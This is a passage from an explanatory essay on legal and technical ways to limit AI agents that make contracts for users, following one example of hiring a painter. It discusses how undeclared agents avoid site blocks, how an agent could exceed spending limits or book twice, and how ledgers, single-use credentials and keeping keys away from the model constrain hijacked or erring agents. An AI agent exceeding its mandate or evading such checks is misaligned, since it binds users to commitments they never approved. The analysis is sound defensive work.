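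Using the signing key every day would also be tedious. Wei's certificates last at most 24 hours, and the principal's signature on each new one must cover a fresh random number. If the search for a painter takes three weeks, Ana has to sign about 21 times. Wei mentions automatic renewal, but a program can renew the delegation only if it can use Ana's key without her. She might well be tempted to store the PIN, which would let the agent sign contracts too.

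It would be better for Ana to sign one readable delegation for the whole job. A provider could then issue short-lived login certificates under it until it expires or she withdraws it. Remote signing at the higher level of sole control would suit this, since it ties her approval to the exact text. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose is close to this arrangement, because it has its own expiry date and can point to a service for revoking it.

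Ana couldn't use her existing card with Wei's scheme in any case. The issuer has to check the agent's powers against a list of what the principal may delegate, which must be in the principal's own certificate. Wei proposed the format for that list only in August 2026, so Belgian certificates presumably don't include one. The state would have to add the list, or Ana would need another certificate just for appointing agents.

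### What exists in 2026

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can be applied to agents. It did not propose a new certificate. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

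Much about agent identity is still undecided. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists questions NIST has put to industry, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether it should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation. The firm also reports that NIST's project leaves out, for now, external agents from untrusted sources, which is what Ana's agent is to a painter or a small booking site.

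In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These matter for agents because a stolen token can let somebody pose as an agent. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is also at an early stage. In October 2025, its working group on AI and identity published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper whose lead author, South, was also the lead author of the three-token proposal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* covers, among other cases, agents that act for several users at once, for which a certificate naming one principal would not be enough. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) came from a subgroup that studies threats to such systems.

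Companies have more identity tools for agents than consumers do. Fisher reports that many vendors are building registries and credentials for agents, and that businesses can already use OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software inside an organisation. Zhou and Zhang note that two common protocols for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, standardise authentication but define only broad categories of permission.

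Figures on actual use are poorly supported. Sharif's draft states that 70% of enterprises have agents in production in 2026 but only 21.9% treat them as independent entities with their own identity and access controls, and it cites no survey for either number. Governments are not clearly ahead of enterprises. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes an official, Doug Cossa, as saying that US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

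Consumers like Ana have the fewest options. Fisher says a business can't control a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer, particularly if she has shared her login. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators bound to their users' identities, but Fisher says this work is still in its early phases. He expects people to keep sharing credentials until the secure method is also the easy one. For now, if Ana's agent has to log in to a booking site, it will most likely use her login.

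## Can an agent that may only log in still bind its principal?

An agent that may only log in can usually still bind its principal. Suppose Ana's agent logs in to the booking site as Ana, finds the painter's quotation of €2,900 and clicks "order". A painting contract needs an offer and an acceptance but not a signature, so it doesn't matter that nobody used a signing key. People can accept an offer by e-mail, over the telephone or with a nod.

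This seriously weakens the comparison with the Kids-ID. A ten-year-old can click "order" too, but the law on minors lets her or her parents escape most large contracts. That law is her main protection, and the missing signing certificate adds little. Ana is an adult, so she has no such protection when software clicks "order" in her account.

EU consumer law adds a formality for online orders. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, the trader has to label the order button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, or the consumer isn't bound. The label is meant to make people notice that they are about to spend money, but an agent can click the button however it is labelled.

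### What a missing signing certificate does block

Some acts do need a particular form. German law has clear examples:

| Act | Is a click enough? | Is a qualified signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a painter | Yes | Yes |
| Limiting an employment contract to a fixed term | No | Yes |
| Dismissing an employee | No | No, it takes a handwritten signature on paper |
| Guaranteeing someone else's debt as a private person | No | No, it takes a handwritten signature on paper |
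| Selling a flat | No | No, it takes a notary |
| Making a will without a notary | No | No, the whole text must be in the person's handwriting |

Withholding the signing key matters only for acts, such as concluding a fixed-term employment contract, that need more than a click but can be completed with a qualified signature. This is useful protection for an employer whose agent handles recruitment. But most consumers will want agents to buy things and book services, and withholding the key prevents almost none of those transactions.

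In Belgium, where Ana lives, the price also matters. Under Article 8.9 of the Civil Code, proving a contract worth €3,500 or more against a private person normally requires a signed document. Below that amount, any evidence is allowed, so the painter could use the site's records to prove a €2,900 booking. For a €3,600 booking, a simple electronic signature might be enough, but he would have to persuade the court that the agent's click was one.

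In the United States, an agent without a signing key may still be able to sign. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so clicking "I agree" can qualify. The Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract or signature solely because it is electronic. It excludes wills, divorce and adoption, court documents, and notices of eviction or heating shutoff, for which other laws may still require paper.

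Most states have a similar statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Its drafters noted that someone may use a private key only to access a system, without intending to sign anything. US law thus distinguishes logging in from signing by the person's intent, while the Belgian card has a separate key for each.

### Contracts made by software

A contract traditionally needs two parties who intend to agree, and it isn't obvious that a program can intend anything. Legislators have dealt with this by treating the program as a tool of the person who uses it.

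Under the E-SIGN Act, a court may not reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it. The term means a program that acts without anyone reviewing its actions at the time, so it covers Ana's agent. This protection applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act doesn't define when an action is attributable.

Under UETA, two programs can make a contract even if no individual knew about it, and so can a program and a person. According to the drafters, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. An order is attributable to Ana if it was her act, which includes the acts of software she uses as a tool. The painter may prove this in any way, for example by showing that the order came through a secure login.

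The drafters had simple programs in mind, such as one that orders more goods when stock runs low. Ana instead gave an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent chose the site, the painter and the timing. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn and devise their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The UN's commission on international trade law addressed AI more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a state enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action belongs to. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who used the system to carry it out. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Ana set the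 task and gets the painted flat, so the order is most likely hers, even though the operator controls much of how the agent works.

UNCITRAL uses "attribution" narrowly, to mean connecting an action to a person instead of to the machine. Attribution doesn't settle who is liable or prove that the message came from Ana's agent.

| | What connects Ana to the order? | Must she know about this order? |
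|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act | Other law attributes the agent's action to her | No |
| UETA | It was her act, including through software she uses | No |
| UNCITRAL model law | She used the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure | No |

None of them requires a signing key.

### When the software makes a mistake

If the agent clicks "order" at €3,400, above Ana's limit, the order is still attributed to her under the UNCITRAL model law, because the fact that she didn't expect it is not enough on its own to deny attribution. The general principle is that people who use an automated system in their dealings bear the risk of what it does.

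Article 8, which states may leave out, makes an exception to this. The painter can't rely on the order if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. At €3,400 she would probably fail to show either, because people know that AI agents sometimes misread instructions, and €3,400 is a believable price for painting a flat. At €34,000 she would have a much better case, at least against a painter who had read the order.

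UETA gives people more protection from their own mistakes than from their software's. If Ana typed the wrong figure into a site's automated system and had no chance to correct it, she could escape the order by promptly telling the site and returning whatever she had received, provided she hadn't benefited from it. If her agent enters the wrong figure, she can't use this rule and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

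Singapore's Court of Appeal applied that general law to trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded with its own software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off outside price data. B2C2's program then offered ether at a default price its programmer had set for such an event, about 10 bitcoin each, or some 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system had meanwhile calculated that certain customers no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether for them at that price to close their positions. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

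B2C2 won its contract claim. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, and the majority found no mistake that would undo them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited an error, the majority considered what its programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had not set the default price in order to profit from other people's mistakes. Lord Mance dissented because he thought it was enough that any reasonable trader who saw the prices of those trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

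The majority's test depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It is hard to apply to an AI agent, whose developers can't foresee most of what it will do and know nothing about Ana's flat. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose knowledge should count, but left the question to judges. Lord Mance's approach seems easier to use with AI agents, because a court can ask what a sensible person would have thought of the order without having to identify a programmer.

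Businesses can't easily avoid responsibility for their software either. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said the reduced bereavement fare could be claimed afterwards, but another page on the airline's site ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

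The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to settle whether a chatbot can make a contract. Its small-claims rulings also don't bind other courts. Still, blaming the software was a weak defence for the airline, though it may be slightly stronger for a consumer who didn't build her agent and can't inspect it.

### Actual and apparent authority

If Ana had sent a human assistant, the painter's claim would depend on the assistant's authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. Ana's instruction would give the assistant actual authority to book at €2,900, even if the painter didn't know about the instruction. Apparent authority rests on the other side's justified trust, as in the Swedish BankID case, and could bind Ana to €3,400 even though she forbade that price.

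*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) applies these rules to AI agents under European law. In most civil-law systems, an agent's act binds the principal only if it falls within the powers the principal granted, subject to apparent authority. Rida concludes that an order that goes beyond the user's clear instructions is unenforceable against the user, who can seek compensation from the tool's provider for any loss.

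That is probably too optimistic for Ana. The exception for apparent authority covers her most likely dispute, because the painter can't see her limit and the order came from her account.

A court may instead treat the agent as Ana's tool, as the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) does with programs. This could leave Ana worse off. If a human assistant exceeds Ana's instructions, she can say that the assistant acted without authority. A tool can't hold authority, so its message counts as her own, and she has to argue about how the painter should have understood it.

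### Would a "login-only" mark warn the painter?

If the agent has its own certificate and the booking site labels each of its messages "AI agent, cannot accept quotations", a painter who receives an acceptance at €3,400 can hardly claim that he reasonably relied on it. The label helps Ana even if a court treats the agent as a tool, because it changes how a sensible reader would understand the message. It would also help her under Article 8 of the model law, because she had less reason to expect an acceptance from an agent that wasn't supposed to accept anything, and the painter knew this.

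The label is less useful at €2,900. Actual authority depends on what Ana told the agent, and she told it to hire someone. The painter could argue that she had authorised the booking and that the label was wrong, but he would need evidence, such as her instruction in the operator's logs.

| Price the agent accepts | The painter sees no label | The painter sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| €2,900 | Ana is bound | Ana may be bound if he can prove her instruction |
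| €3,400 | Ana is probably bound | Ana is probably not bound |

Ana's own conduct can also weaken the label's effect. If she finds the €3,400 booking in her calendar and lets the painter start work, she has probably ratified it, meaning she has approved the unauthorised act afterwards. If her agent has already made ten bookings on the site and she paid for all of them, the painter has some reason to ignore the label on the eleventh.

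A "login-only" label would not be enough to show that an agent can't bind its principal. Most people who shop online have no signing certificate, but their orders still bind them. A painter who learns that an agent can't sign therefore has no particular reason to think it can't place an order. The label has to show whether the agent may make commitments for its principal.

The restriction also has to reach the other party, who sees only what the site shows him. If the site's operator knows about the restriction and he doesn't, the result may depend on whether the operator was acting for him.

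The site's terms could also override the label by treating every order from a logged-in account as the customer's own. The UNCITRAL model law lets the parties agree on their own attribution procedure, including through a platform's rules, and contract out of Article 8. EU law on unfair consumer terms might protect Ana from such a term, but companies have more freedom to agree on attribution. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for companies, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

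### Agents that don't declare themselves

An agent that uses Ana's ordinary browser session carries no label. The most important litigation about such agents so far is between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant that can shop on request. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

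Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string (a short text that identifies software to a website) showing that an agent was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-access laws, and in March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

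The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer but never access Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

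Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case was about hacking laws, but Ana and the painter could use the same arguments. Amazon attributed the assistant's actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. That argument would help Ana, because it attributes the order to the operator. Perplexity replied that the software has no intent apart from what the user tells it to do, which would help the painter. The court concluded that the assistant is the user's tool, which fits Perplexity's view and is also how UETA and UNCITRAL treat software.

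The Ninth Circuit, however, limited its holding to computer access on the evidence before it and did not rule on contracts. It noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and whether more control over the assistant would change the result. Amazon may still restrict agents through its terms of service.

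The dispute also shows why operators may dislike a login-only credential. The shop can easily block an agent that declares itself, while an undeclared agent may get in. If the label that protects Ana also stops her agent from reaching the painter, it is of little use.

### Checks on the order itself

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends preparing for both declared and undeclared agents. An undeclared agent may send the same cookies and device signals as its user, so a service can't rely on detecting it. Loosemore argues that a valid session shows control of the account, not that a human performed the action.

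If an agent does declare itself, the service should check the operator's digital signature and whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Before anything important, the service should also put limits on the act itself, which work even if the agent has presented no evidence. On the booking site, they could look like this:

1. Ana sets a spending cap of €3,000 in her account, and the site refuses the order at €3,400.
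2. Before it accepts an order at €2,900, the site sends the painter's name, the job and the price to her phone and asks her to confirm.
3. Once she confirms, the site sends her a receipt.
4. She can cancel free of charge for a day, before the painter buys any materials.

This would solve much of the problem with clicks. It wouldn't matter who pressed the button, because the press would take effect only after Ana confirmed it. Her confirmation is also better evidence for the painter than a login. As with remote signing, though, these checks protect her only if the agent can't confirm in her place or raise the cap.

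Loosemore summarises the signature check as "No signature, no entry", but a service can apply it only to software it recognises as software. The check might turn away an honest agent from a small developer because it lacks a signature, while an undeclared agent gets in through the customer's session. The limits on the act would therefore have to apply to everyone, including customers who act for themselves and may find the extra questions annoying.

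Some orders are easier to undo than others. Ana can cancel a booking with a painter, but she can't reverse the work once he has painted the flat. EU law already lets consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. If Ana asks the painter to start during that time and then withdraws, she has to pay for the work done so far, and she can lose the right to withdraw once he has finished. An agent that ticks "please start immediately" to get an earlier date could therefore weaken her best option for undoing the order.

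A receipt lets Ana discover a bad order in time, but ignoring it can count against her, given how the Nordic courts treated eID holders who never checked.

Loosemore finds early payment schemes encouraging because they combine a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. The approach also depends on the service being able to build such checks. A painter who takes bookings by e-mail can't offer spending caps, though he could ring Ana before buying the paint. And if every site asks her to confirm every order, she has to do much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

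## Can a person sign in advance for what an agent will do?

A person can sign in advance for what an agent will do if she signs limits that somebody else can check. Ana could keep her signing key to herself, give her agent a credential that can only be used to log in, and sign a mandate stating what the agent may agree to. The painter could then use the login to find out whose agent he is dealing with, and the mandate to check whether it may hire him.

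If Ana only logs in, the agent can still bind her by clicking "order", but the best evidence of what she allowed is probably in the operator's logs. A mandate signed in advance would give the painter his own evidence. Payment companies are building several versions of such mandates, which work best for goods with a catalogue number. A painting job is harder to cover, partly because every job is different and partly because somebody has to keep count of what the agent has already agreed to.

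### One contract or a set of limits

Ana can sign either after the agent has found a painter or before it starts looking. If she signs after, she can sign the finished contract, with the painter's name, her address and the price of €2,900. Her signature covers only the hash of that text. If she signs before, no contract exists yet, so she signs limits instead: one painter, €3,000 at most, within seven days. The agent can then choose any contract within those limits.

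Zhou and Zhang's survey of access control uses "grant" for a set of limits on a task and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Zhou and Zhang point out that grants are hard to write because an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task. Ana doesn't know which painters are free next month, and her agent will only find out by asking them.

Signing limits in advance is a little like signing a blank page, because the agent fills in the details later. But anyone who checks the mandate can see the limits, and so can tell that a €3,400 contract exceeds a €3,000 limit.

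### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The current version has two types of mandate, according to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. A payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the amount, the recipient and the card or account. Either type can be "closed", meaning it applies to one finished transaction, or "open", meaning it contains limits for a future one.

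If Ana is present when her agent is ready to book, the process goes like this:

1. The booking site signs a record of the order, with the job and the price of €2,900.
2. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the site's signed order.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model in it, shows Ana the mandates. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the software signs them.
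4. A credential provider, such as her digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The site compares the checkout mandate with its own record of the order and takes the payment.

Her approval cannot be used for any other order, as with remote signing at the higher level of sole control. So neither mandate works if somebody changes the price to €3,400 after the third step.

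If Ana wants the agent to book while she is away, she approves open mandates before the search begins. AP2's *Flow Examples* shows how the documents are linked. The open mandates contain her limits and the agent's public key. The open payment mandate also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can combine it with a different shopping task. Once the agent finds a painter, it signs closed mandates with its own key. Each contains the hashes of the order and the corresponding open mandate. The site and the payment companies receive both the open and closed mandates and check that the order stays within Ana's limits.

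| Who signs | Ana is present | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The booking site | The finished order | The finished order |
| Ana | That order and its payment | Her limits, with the agent's public key |
| The agent | Nothing | The order and payment it has chosen |

So an agent that acts alone still signs something. In AP2's sample documents, its signature covers a fresh random number and the recipient's name, as a login might, but it also covers the payment amount. This signature shows that the agent named in the mandate chose this order, while the permission comes from Ana's earlier signature. A login-only key could make such a signature, because showing where a message came from is an accepted purpose of the digitalSignature bit. But the agent is doing more than logging in, and an issuer of login-only certificates would have to decide whether to allow that.

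The protocol also limits what each company learns. The payment companies receive the hash of the order but not its contents. They could still work out the contents by hashing each item on a short list of possible purchases and looking for a match, so AP2 requires the merchant to sign the order with a method that adds randomness. The price limit goes to the payment companies and not to the merchant, so the painter can't raise his quotation to exactly €3,000, as he could with the delegation tokens described earlier. But a limit he can't see also gives Ana less legal protection.

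### Whose key signs for Ana?

"Ana signs" can mean two things in AP2. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes a model in which an outside issuer that merchants trust gives Ana a credential, and she signs the mandate with her own key. She can use the same credential with many agents. In the alternative model, merchants trust the company that provides the agent. That company asks for her consent in its app and then signs with its own key, so she needs no credential.

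The alternative is easier for consumers but gives the painter weaker evidence, because he has to rely on the provider's records if Ana denies setting a €3,000 limit. The provider is hardly neutral, since its agent may have caused the dispute. AP2 requires the provider to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key, but the painter can't check whether it has done so.

Neither model requires a qualified signature, and a painting contract doesn't need one. But without one, the painter might find it harder to prove later that Ana approved the mandate, rather than somebody holding her unlocked phone.

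### Visa identifies the agent, Mastercard records the limits

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is closer to a login-only credential. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its request to the merchant's server, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the merchant, or a company that runs its web infrastructure, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

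The agent tells the merchant that it wants to look at or buy a product, whether the customer already has an account there and, optionally, how she will pay. None of this is a limit signed by Ana, so an approved agent's signature is equally valid whether the agent accepts €2,900 or €3,400. The protocol helps a booking site admit shopping agents and keep out other bots. A site could use it alongside AP2, which leaves the identification of agents to other protocols.

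Mastercard's scheme, by contrast, records what the customer authorised. *Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record, developed with Google and designed to fit AP2, that consumers, merchants and card issuers can all rely on. The published specification is still a draft, version 0.1. Legal Context Protocol, a website that summarises such schemes, describes a first layer in which an issuer ties the consumer's identity to a payment card for about a year, and a second in which the consumer signs an authorisation with limits. Mastercard advises merchants in its Agent Pay programme to validate a chain of three layers, the last of which presumably records what the agent chose.

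AP2 and Verifiable Intent may well merge. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, reports that their developers have given both to the alliance, which is to turn them into a common standard.

For now, a mandate protects Ana only at sites that require one. AP2 can be used with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the rest of an online purchase. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the mandates become active only if the merchant and the agent's platform both support them. Elsewhere, the agent can use the ordinary checkout page, where nobody checks her limits.

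### Two contracts at €2,900

Suppose Ana's mandate allows her agent to book one painter for at most €3,000 within seven days. On Tuesday the agent books a painter for €2,900. On Wednesday, perhaps because it never received the confirmation, it books another at the same price.

The second booking is stopped only if the agent's software entered "€3,000 at most" as a limit on the total. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has one field for the size of each payment, called the amount range, and another for the total, called the budget. An amount range of up to €3,000 allows both bookings, because each is €2,900. To check the budget, the verifier adds the new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate. The sum is €2,900 on Tuesday, which is within the limit, and €5,800 on Wednesday, which exceeds it.

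| Check | Tuesday's booking | Wednesday's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's signature and the agent's key | Passes | Passes |
| Within seven days | Passes | Passes |
| One painting job in the order | Passes | Passes |
| At most €3,000 per payment | Passes | Passes |
| At most €3,000 in total | Passes | Fails |
| Mandate not used before | Passes | Fails |

If the limit is per payment, both orders pass every check on the amount, and Ana may owe €5,800. The condition "one painter" doesn't prevent this, because each order contains exactly one job and neither painter sees the other's order.

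The last two checks need a record of earlier purchases, and it isn't certain that anybody keeps one. If the agent pays the first painter by card and the second through another provider, each provider sees a single payment of €2,900. Ana can prevent this by restricting the mandate to one card. Not every verifier keeps a running total, either. FARIGATE, a vendor whose gateway checks AP2 mandates, says in its documentation that the gateway records limits on total spending and repeated use but does not yet enforce them.

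AP2 does have a rule against using a mandate twice. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present it again unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the merchant or payment company rejected the first attempt. But this puts the duty on the agent, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests letting ordinary code control the agent's key and check each mandate before signing. Payment companies *may* also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Requiring them to do so would be safer, since they have no interest in making Ana's purchase twice.

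Even with a correctly enforced limit on total payments, an agent can commit Ana to more than her budget, because the limit doesn't count money she has agreed to pay later. Many painters take a deposit and send the bill after the work. If each painter charges €500 when the agent books, the total is €1,000, well within the budget, although Ana has two contracts worth €5,800. AP2's standard limits on the order cover only the merchants and the items, so a limit on the contract price would need a new field.

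The units could also cause trouble. According to AP2, the maximum payment is a whole number of cents, so €3,000 becomes 300000. But the example next to that definition has a maximum of 100.50, and the budget example has 1000.00. If one program writes Ana's €3,000 limit in euros and another reads it in cents, the limit shrinks to €30. If the first writes it in cents and the second reads it in euros, it grows to €300,000.

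### Checking authority at the last moment

Keeping a running total may not be enough if the agent sends both bookings in the same second. Each check could find that Ana has spent nothing so far and approve €2,900.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a system that reserves the money before it permits a payment. They work at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements, but it deals with several problems that AP2 leaves to implementers.

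Their Authority Protocol keeps one record of who may act for an organisation, whether the delegate is a person or an AI agent. In their example, Jane, the finance director of Acme Corp, may approve payments to suppliers of up to $100,000 each, with a second approver above $25,000. She may also delegate to a purchasing agent, but only for payments to approved cloud-services suppliers, up to $5,000 each and $25,000 per month. The agent's only authority is this narrower part of what the company gave Jane, and the agent can't pass it on.

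For an ordinary $3,800 invoice, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The system computes a hash from the payer, payee, amount, currency, account and other details.
2. Ordinary software checks the company's current rules, the agent's limits and the evidence about the supplier.
3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the agent's monthly allowance.
4. The system issues a credential for this exact payment. It lasts for seconds or minutes and works once.
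5. The software that submits the payment computes the hash again from the final instruction. If it matches, the software uses up the credential and sends the money.

Suppose two $4,000 requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance is left. The ledger handles them one at a time. It reserves $4,000 for the first, which leaves $1,000, so the second fails. In Ana's case, the ledger would reserve €2,900 for the first painter, leaving €100 for the second.

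The design also separates logging in from making a commitment, much as the Belgian card does. The agent can use its session credential to read invoices and propose payments, but payment systems must not accept that credential as authority to pay. Only the single-use credential can authorise a payment, and the AI model can't issue one to itself. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and another authorised person must approve the hash of that payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next payment.

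Blackburn and colleagues' Authority Protocol is also stricter than AP2 about withdrawn permission. Suppose Ana signs her mandate on Monday and her cousin offers to paint the flat on Wednesday. On Thursday, her signature and the limits in the mandate still verify. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandate in its sample purchase, a limited-edition sneaker for at most $200, lasts an hour. But painters don't answer within an hour, and the checks AP2 prescribes don't include asking whether the user has changed her mind. In the Authority Protocol, the record of Jane's grant is only evidence that she once made it. Anyone relying on the grant has to check at that point that it still holds, either live or, for low-risk payments, against a recent signed list.

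All this requires a central system that everyone has to use. If the agent can reach another payment method that doesn't consult the ledger, the reservation protects nobody. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could compromise ChainIT's own infrastructure, and that a hijacked agent may still be able to use its key. They also designed the system around organisations like Acme, which has a governing body and a payments department. Ana has neither, but her bank could run a simple version, with one reservation per mandate, which would cover most of what she needs.

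Other researchers have tried to repair the AP2 protocol itself. Its hashes already stop a thief from attaching a stolen closed mandate to a different order, and a thief who copies an open mandate can't close it without the agent's key. These protections alone don't stop the agent from replaying an open mandate by closing it twice. According to Blackburn and colleagues, Lan and colleagues have added a rule that each mandate works only once and a run-time check that ties the mandate to the context in which it is used. Both are meant to work even when several requests arrive at the same time.

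### A careful painter

Ana's actual instruction may have been longer: "Find me a careful painter, someone who won't ruin the parquet, for at most €3,000." A data field can hold the price limit but not the requirement that the painter be careful.

AP2 lets developers add new types of limit if they define an exact method for checking each one. "Careful" would therefore have to be replaced by something a program can test, such as an average rating of 4.5 from at least 20 customers, or liability insurance. These substitutes are useful, but a painter with excellent reviews may still break a window, and a careful painter who started last month has no reviews. Custom limits also restrict the choice of painters, because software must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. A mandate with a custom "careful" field would work only at booking sites that have adopted that field.

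Even "one painter" is hard to express in AP2, because its list of permitted items uses catalogue numbers. These suit a sneaker in size 9, but a painter writes a quotation for a particular flat, so no catalogue number exists when Ana signs. She could list five painters she would accept, but finding them was the agent's job. Or the site could offer a standard item called "interior painting, two rooms", which would leave out the colour, the number of coats and who moves the wardrobe.

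The agent also writes the mandate that Ana signs, and AP2 leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. The trusted surface then shows her the mandate, and everything after her approval depends on exact checks. Her signature is evidence that she approved a maximum of €3,000 per payment, but not that she noticed "per payment" or would have accepted a second painter. The documentation therefore goes too far when it presents this approval as proof of what the user intended, and so as an answer to AI models that misread instructions.

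AP2 addresses part of this problem. Before acting alone, the agent must state its understanding of what to buy, and the user must confirm it. A merchant who is unsure whether an order meets the customer's needs, for example because she didn't ask for a specific product, can also require her to come back and approve it herself. A conscientious painter might do this, but one who is short of work probably won't.

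The mandate could include Ana's full instruction in ordinary language next to the fields, as Wei's certificate draft allows. If the painter could read the sentence about the parquet before accepting the job, he would find it harder to argue that she didn't care who came.

### A power of attorney in a wallet

The EU's digital identity wallet may offer a more official way to store a mandate. It can hold electronic attestations, which are signed statements about a person, such as that she has a degree or a driving licence. Rida suggests that an attestation could read "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", and that a merchant could check it online.

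This would have legal advantages over a payment company's format. Nobody in the EU may refuse an attestation just because it is electronic, and one from a qualified provider or an official source can have the same legal effect as a paper document. A booking site in Ghent could check a mandate from a Portuguese customer even if it had never heard of the company behind her agent. Rida cautions that everyday use depends on detailed EU rules and a timetable that were still incomplete in December 2025.

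Rida's example is ambiguous in the same way as Ana's mandate, because "up to €100" could apply to each purchase or to all of them together. A standard format makes limits easier to exchange but doesn't make them clearer.

It's also unclear what the issuer of such an attestation would vouch for. A company's directors often appear in a public register, so an issuer can confirm who may represent the company, but no register records what Ana wants done with her flat. The issuer could confirm that she asked for the attestation, but her own qualified signature on a mandate would show that just as well.

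A digital power of attorney is harder to withdraw than a paper one, which the principal can take back. An agent can send copies to twenty booking sites in a minute, and Ana can't collect them. She would have to rely on an expiry date and on sites that check whether she has revoked it.

### Is permission for a class of contracts enough?

A mandate shows that Ana permitted a class of contracts, not that she agreed to the one her agent made. The law has long accepted this kind of general permission. People give relatives powers of attorney over their bank accounts, and companies let buyers place orders that no director sees.

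For the painter, a checked mandate is better than a login because it shows that somebody gave this agent permission to hire a painter. If the mandate was signed with Ana's own key, he doesn't need the operator's logs to prove the permission.

Ana gets less from it than the painter does. If the painter could see the limits, she can more easily refuse a contract that exceeds them, but she also loses most of her grounds for refusing one within them. By signing for any painter at up to €3,000, she has accepted even the worst painter at that price. AP2's documentation argues that limits contain the damage even if the agent chooses badly. They do cap the payment, but a bad painter can also cause damage, such as to a parquet floor, that costs more than €3,000 to repair.

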